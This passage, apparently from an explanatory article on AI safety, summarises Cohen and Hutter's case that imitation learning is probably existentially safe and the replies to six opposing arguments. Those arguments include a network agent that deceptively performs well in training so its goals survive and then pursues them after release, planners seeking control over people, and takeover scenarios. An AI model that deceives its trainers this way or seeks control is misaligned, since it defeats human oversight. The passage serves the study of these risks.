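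Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the principle in their title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". In the example, this would mean replacing the average with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the administrator gives the deletion, as the cautious imitator does. If one plausible model rules out the deletion, the penalty is infinite again. They describe this alternative as theoretical, and an exact version would presumably be as hard to compute as the cautious imitator.

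### The dispute over catastrophic risk

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even very advanced programs would probably not cause human extinction if they learned only by imitating people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. A program that did both would be a terrible imitation of a human, which an advanced imitator should not be. Cohen and Hutter also reply to six arguments for the opposite view.

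Some of these arguments concern a goal-seeking process inside the imitator. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that a program that predicts people's plans must be able to plan, and its planning process might try to gain control over people to achieve its ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that computing a plan is different from carrying it out. To predict a manager, the program may work out which emails would get a computer factory built, but the emails have no effect unless something sends them. In an earlier version of Yudkowsky's argument, the process chooses what to think about in order to predict accurately, and wants control of the world to predict better. Cohen and Hutter answer that all its past effects were inside the computation, so the simplest account of its own actions gives it no reason to try to affect the outside world.

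Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a subtler danger in 2019. A network might contain an agent that performs well during training only so that training won't change its goals, and pursues those goals after release. Cohen and Hutter think training an imitator would gradually remove such an agent. During training, the agent's only useful contribution is to approve the output of the part of the network that imitates, and a fixed "yes" would work equally well. They admit this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. They also object that the original examples involved agents trained on reward, although Hubinger believes his group's argument applies to all kinds of training.

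Other arguments concern how an imitator generalises. David Krueger suggested that an imitator might learn "achieve this in the best possible way" instead of "achieve this as a human would", because the first rule may be simpler. Cohen and Hutter answer that the rule has to explain all of the data, and that even people's most careful work is easy to tell apart from perfect planning. Gwern Branwen imagined a model that treats its own output as the story of a superintelligence and continues the plot, which would be an extreme case of self-delusion. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author wouldn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of the author's story wouldn't contain a plan that works. Paul Christiano argues that a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are generating its data and will insert harmful errors at the right moment. Cohen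 and Hutter consider this hypothesis needlessly complicated, since a model without the beings explains the same data.

These replies seem to show that extinction isn't the likely result of imitation, which was Cohen and Hutter's main aim. Their positive argument is weaker because it assumes that an imitator that predicts people well will also act like them, and it may not, because of compounding error and self-delusion. But these failures would more often make a program clumsy than powerful, so they are a better reason to expect accidents than a takeover.

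A more serious difficulty is that no person has ever had the opportunities an advanced program might have. If a million copies of an imitator worked together at high speed, no recording would cover their situation, and we could only guess what a human would do in it. A faithful imitator also reproduces rare behaviour as often as it occurs in people. If one person in a million would agree to help plan an attack, a perfect imitator of randomly chosen people would agree about a thousand times in a billion requests.

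Ortega raises a different concern, that an agent acquires new drives and objectives from the behaviour it copies, because that behaviour encodes preferences. These drives and objectives operate independently of any reward function the agent already has. He suggests that choosing the training data carefully, perhaps as a specially designed curriculum, might become central. His concern is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's argument, which relies on the imitator behaving as people do, but it means the imitator is only as safe as the people it copies. If salespeople mislead their customers, a faithful imitator will mislead them too, and asking the salespeople when in doubt won't help, because they would do the same.

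Cohen and Hutter restrict their claim to imitators. They regard agents that plan far ahead to maximise reward as a real threat, and want regulators to limit the spread of such agents without burdening imitators. Many current systems don't fit neatly into either category. The leading language models first learn to predict text and then learn from reward, so the argument that imitation is safe applies only to the first stage of their training. For $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, the argument doesn't strictly cover even that stage, because the system learns from demonstrations but uses a reward from the start to judge the actions in them.
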